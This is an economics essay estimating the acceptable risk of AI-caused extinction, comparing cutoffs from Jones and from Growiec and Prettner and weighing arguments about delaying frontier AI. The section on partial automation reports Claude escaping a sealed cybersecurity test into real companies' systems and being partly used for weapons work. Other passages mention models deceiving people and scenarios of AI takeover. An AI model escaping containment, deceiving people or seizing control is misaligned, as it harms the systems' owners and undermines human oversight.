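Jones calculates the cutoff by comparing AI with no AI. If AI brings 10% growth, the cutoff is 35% for γ just above 1, 4.9% for γ = 2 and 1.9% for γ = 3. If AI brings a singularity, the cutoff rises only to 7.1% for γ = 2 and 2.6% for γ = 3. The next table repeats his comparison and adds new calculations for a society that could have a safe doubling instead.

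| AI brings | Alternative | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | No AI | 36% | 10% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth | Safe doubling | 30% | 5.0% | 1.2% | No risk |
| A doubling, then 10% growth | Safe doubling | 34% | 7.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Singularity | No AI | Any risk | 17% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Singularity | Safe doubling | Any risk | 12% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

In the second row, society has to choose between the doubling and the faster growth, and at γ = 3 the doubling is better even if the faster growth carries no risk. The third row is a fairer comparison because full automation also brings the doubling. In that row, a safe doubling cuts the acceptable risk to about half of Jones's figure at γ = 2. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the safe doubling hardly changes the acceptable risk.

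The safe alternative has an even stronger effect in Jones's simpler model, where each year of 10% growth carries a 1% chance of extinction. Another year of growth is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. With logarithmic utility, Jones's planner continues for 40 years, until consumption has risen 55-fold, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If consumption has already doubled safely, the planner still continues for 33 years. But at γ = 2, the doubling raises the value of a year of life from 6 years' consumption to 13, so the planner does not accept even one year of growth.

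This model is also very sensitive to the risk. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2%, the threshold is five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth six years' consumption, so the planner never starts, even with logarithmic utility.

### When the danger comes, and what else is at stake

The table assumes that the danger and the faster growth both arrive today. But in the central case, with γ at 1.5 and a doubling in both futures, 10% growth starts only in year 20. The cutoff is 5.8% if the danger also comes in year 20, because people then risk only their life from that point on. It falls to 4.0% if the danger comes today, because they risk the next twenty years as well.

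The danger could plausibly come early and the reward late. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes its title from a recent essay by Jones, who also warns that the harm may come sooner. In the slowest case considered earlier, growth speeds up only after 75 years. A risk taken today for that reward should be no higher than 0.8% at γ = 1.5 and 0.1% at γ = 2.

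Longer lives can raise the cutoff far more than any amount of consumption. Jones finds that if AI halves mortality as well as bringing a singularity, the cutoff at γ = 2 rises from 7.1% to 30%. If the alternative is a safe doubling, the cutoff is 28% when only full automation halves mortality, but about 3% when partial automation also halves it. With realistic death rates, the effect of medicine might be a third as large, which would lower the 28% cutoff to about 13%.

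The next table gives cutoffs for the central case, using the corrections from the last two sections.

| What full automation brings in year 20 | Danger today | Danger in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth only | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| Also halved mortality, which partial automation achieves at the same time | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Also halved mortality, which partial automation achieves ten years later | 7.4% | 9.8% |
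| Also halved mortality, which partial automation never achieves | 23% | 30% |
| Also new goods that raise the utility ceiling by one unit | 12% | 17% |
| Also 10% more people, on the total view (1% discount rate) | 12% | 14% |
| Wage growth of 2.5%, for a worker without capital | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The total view uses a discount rate of 1% instead of 2%, which raises the value of both futures. At 1%, the partly automated future is worth 729 units and stopping forgoes 95.5, so the cutoff for a danger today is 95.5/(729 + 95.5), or 12%. Only 608 of the 729 units come after year 20, so the cutoff for a danger in that year is 14%.

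A worker without capital should accept much less risk than the average person, because the worker would die with everyone else but would get little of the extra growth. If the worker's wages stopped growing, no risk would be acceptable.

Giving more weight to the distant future makes the acceptable risk depend even more on medicine. When Jones lowers the discount rate so far that future years count almost fully, his singularity cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more value. But if only AI can halve mortality, the cutoff rises to 91%. If a partly automated society could achieve the same medical gains and double its consumption, the cutoff would be about 0.2%. People who care a great deal about future generations therefore need to decide what partial automation can do for medicine before they can settle on an acceptable risk.

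### The risks of partial automation

People can already misuse AI that automates only part of the economy. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* (2026) recounts a Washington Post report that militants in northern Yemen used Anthropic's model, Claude, while developing guidance software for rockets. Claude blocked many of their requests but not all, and the militants failed to build the weapons. There have also been accidents, such as when Claude broke out of a supposedly sealed environment during a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of three real companies.

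If partial automation carries some risk of extinction, the cutoff applies to the risk that full automation adds. Suppose partial automation has a 2% chance of causing extinction and the cutoff is 4%. Society should then accept a total risk of up to 5.9% from full automation, since it would face the 2% risk anyway.

Weak links can make misuse unusually damaging. Jones gives the examples of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology lab. Under the weak-links formula, the losses from disrupting a group of tasks can far exceed the gains from automating it. If the group accounts for 5% of spending and σ is 0.3, machines that were infinitely productive at those tasks would raise total output by 2.2%. An attack that destroyed half of the group's output would lower total output by 7.6%, and one that destroyed nine tenths would lower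 it by 65%. These figures apply to the immediate aftermath, before any repairs or workarounds.

However, even a large economic loss is small next to extinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If Americans alone bore a loss of $500 billion, each would lose about $1,500, or 0.04 units of utility, compared with the central loss of 14.8 units from stopping. Such an incident would matter for the risk cutoff mainly as a warning that something much worse could follow.

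Partial automation could also be dangerous for as long as it lasts. Suppose it carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction every year, and successful full automation would eliminate that risk, perhaps through better defenses against engineered diseases. At γ = 2, the singularity cutoff would rise from 3.6% to 8.2%. But full automation might instead make such dangers worse. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider both possibilities, with vaccines and nuclear disarmament reducing the danger and deadlier pathogens increasing it, and think it is unclear which effect would be larger.

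Many published estimates of the risk need adjusting before they can be compared with these cutoffs, because they give the overall probability that AI causes extinction, which accounts for the chance that nobody builds such an AI. If someone puts the overall risk at 5% and the chance of full automation at 50%, the risk from going ahead is 10%. The estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect range from under 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to over 95% (the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky). For people near either end of that range, no plausible choice of γ would change the decision.

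### Delay compared with a permanent stop

A society that thinks full automation is too dangerous today can wait until it is safer. Jones says of his own model that it may be best to delay until the risk can't be lowered any further, and only then apply the cutoff.

At γ = 2, delaying a singularity by two years loses only about 0.5% of welfare if consumption stays on its ordinary path in the meantime, and 0.3% if consumption has already doubled. The next table gives the loss for other delays starting today, assuming consumption has already doubled. To be worthwhile, a delay must reduce the risk of extinction by roughly as many percentage points as the percentage of welfare it loses.

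| Length of delay | 10% growth, γ = 1 | 10% growth, γ = 1.5 | Singularity, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.03% | 0.008% | 0.005% |
| 90 days | 0.17% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| 2 years | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 10 years | 6.2% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Forever | 34% | 7.1% | 3.6% |

Suppose the risk is 10% today, γ is 1.5 and full automation would bring 10% growth. Going ahead at once has an expected value of 342 units, and stopping forever is worth 353. A two-year delay that cut the risk to 5% would be worth 359. If the delay cut the risk only to 8%, it would still be better than going ahead at once but worse than stopping forever.

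Medical gains increase the welfare lost by waiting. If the singularity would also halve mortality, and partial automation would not, a two-year delay at γ = 2 reduces welfare by 1.2% instead of 0.3%.

Amodei argued in September 2026 that slowing down to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. Current models can act as agents and sometimes deceive people, so researchers now have something relevant to study. He doesn't say how far the risk would fall, but at γ = 1.5 a reduction of half a percentage point would justify a two-year delay. His proposal should lose less welfare than the table implies, because he wants AI to keep improving, but more slowly.

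So far, Anthropic has committed to delays much shorter than two years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Delays this short are worthwhile even if they lower the risk only slightly. At γ = 2, a reduction of about 1 in 18,000 is enough to justify a 14-day delay.

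The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14-day waits achieve almost nothing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. Even if self-improving AI still needed six more generations to become dangerous, which he treats as an optimistic case, six such waits would add only twelve weeks.

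Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he calls for pausing as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international agreement, because the American lead over China is too short for the United States to wait alone. Dario Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If Amodei is right about that, a long delay could raise the risk.

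The disagreement is mostly about how quickly the risk would fall during a delay and who else would keep going. At γ = 1.5, even a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than two percentage points. With logarithmic utility, it would have to lower the risk by about six percentage points.

### Why some estimates are far lower

Growiec and Prettner accept much less risk than Jones. They consider transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people can. These tasks include managing firms and governing countries, and people who kept doing them would hold back the rest of the economy. In their view, explosive growth therefore requires an AI takeover, in which AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. Partial automation would avoid this particular risk as long as people stayed in charge, but it would also rule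 out explosive growth.

They divide the risk into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and, if they don't, that the AI can't correct its goals when circumstances change (p₄). The total probability of catastrophe is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four are one half, the total is 19%.

Growiec and Prettner then compare a world growing at 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over. In their main case, AI raises growth to 30% a year and the discount rate is 3%.

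| | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| If extinction is certain, earliest acceptable date | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |

They prefer γ = 1.5, as in the central case here, and conclude that society should avoid transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe. Yet their cutoff of 0.28% is far below every consumption-only figure for γ = 1.5 in the first table.

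Most of the gap comes from the value they assume for a year of life. They set utility to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, or $17 million, compared with six years' consumption in Jones's work. Using Jones's value but keeping their growth and discount rates would give a cutoff of 16%. Their very low cutoffs for γ above 1 are therefore hard to reconcile with what people pay for safety.

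Their result for logarithmic utility changes less under this correction, rising from 45% to 59%. Their estimate of how much consumption a society with logarithmic utility would give up every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction also changes less, falling from 87.5% to about 80% with Jones's value of life. Giving up 87.5% is less drastic than it sounds, because an economy growing at 30% a year makes up for an eightfold cut in consumption in seven years.

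Growiec and Prettner infer that the world spends far too little on making AI safe. That may well be true, but the amount a society would pay to eliminate a risk isn't necessarily the amount it should spend on measures that might only reduce it slightly. The right amount depends on how much the next dollar of safety research would reduce the risk, which their model leaves out.

They also examine dangers that can't be modeled as a single gamble. If the yearly chance of extinction rose in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, and the AI did nothing to limit it, growth itself would become dangerous and their planner would never accept transformative AI at γ = 1.5.

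### Objections to the expected-utility approach

The cutoff formula treats the probability of extinction as given, but people can influence it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the image of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and whether they hold back dangerous ones. This is a good reason not to treat a cutoff of 4% as permission to take a 3% risk that society could easily reduce to 1%. But society still needs a cutoff to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough.

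Another objection is that extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths. In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider the two different, and that their view would lead to lower cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner attribute the difference to the fact that a population can replace individuals who die, which is impossible once the whole species is gone. If extinction were ten times as bad as the model assumes, the central cutoff of 4.0% would fall to 0.4%. Economists can use the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs to estimate how people value their own risk of death, but they have no similar market evidence for how much worse extinction is.

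The evidence on ordinary deaths also leaves a wide range of cutoffs. The central cutoff is 0.8% if a year of life is worth $1.5 million, the top of the range that Clancy cites, and 3.5% if it is worth the bottom of that range. All these estimates of the value of a year of life come from people's choices about tiny risks and may not apply to a 1-in-20 risk.

A society that takes a 5% risk ten times has only a 60% chance of surviving. harsimony warns that a rule which accepts large risks whenever the benefits are high enough "ensures ruin" if society has to apply it repeatedly. This is less of a danger when utility has a ceiling, because each success leaves less to gain and so lowers the cutoff for the next gamble. At γ = 2, a society without AI that took gambles in quick succession, each exactly at its cutoff, would face a total risk of at most 7.1%, however many gambles it took to reach infinite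 consumption.

The ceiling does not limit the acceptable risk in this way if AI also increases the population, because total welfare can then keep growing. In harsimony's version of the model, AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, and the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 52%. If harsimony also assumes that society is risk-averse about population size, as people are about money, the acceptable risk falls to 36% or 8%, depending on the degree of risk aversion. Nobody has good evidence about which degree is right.

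People would also choose different cutoffs, so it matters who decides. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from growth and so should accept more risk. With logarithmic utility, the cutoff for 10% growth against no AI is 36% for the average American and 56% for someone who consumes a fiftieth as much. But everyone faces the same extinction risk, whatever level they would accept. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company executives to make the decision, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to take risks. Competition could also lead them to accept a risk they would reject if their rivals agreed to stop.
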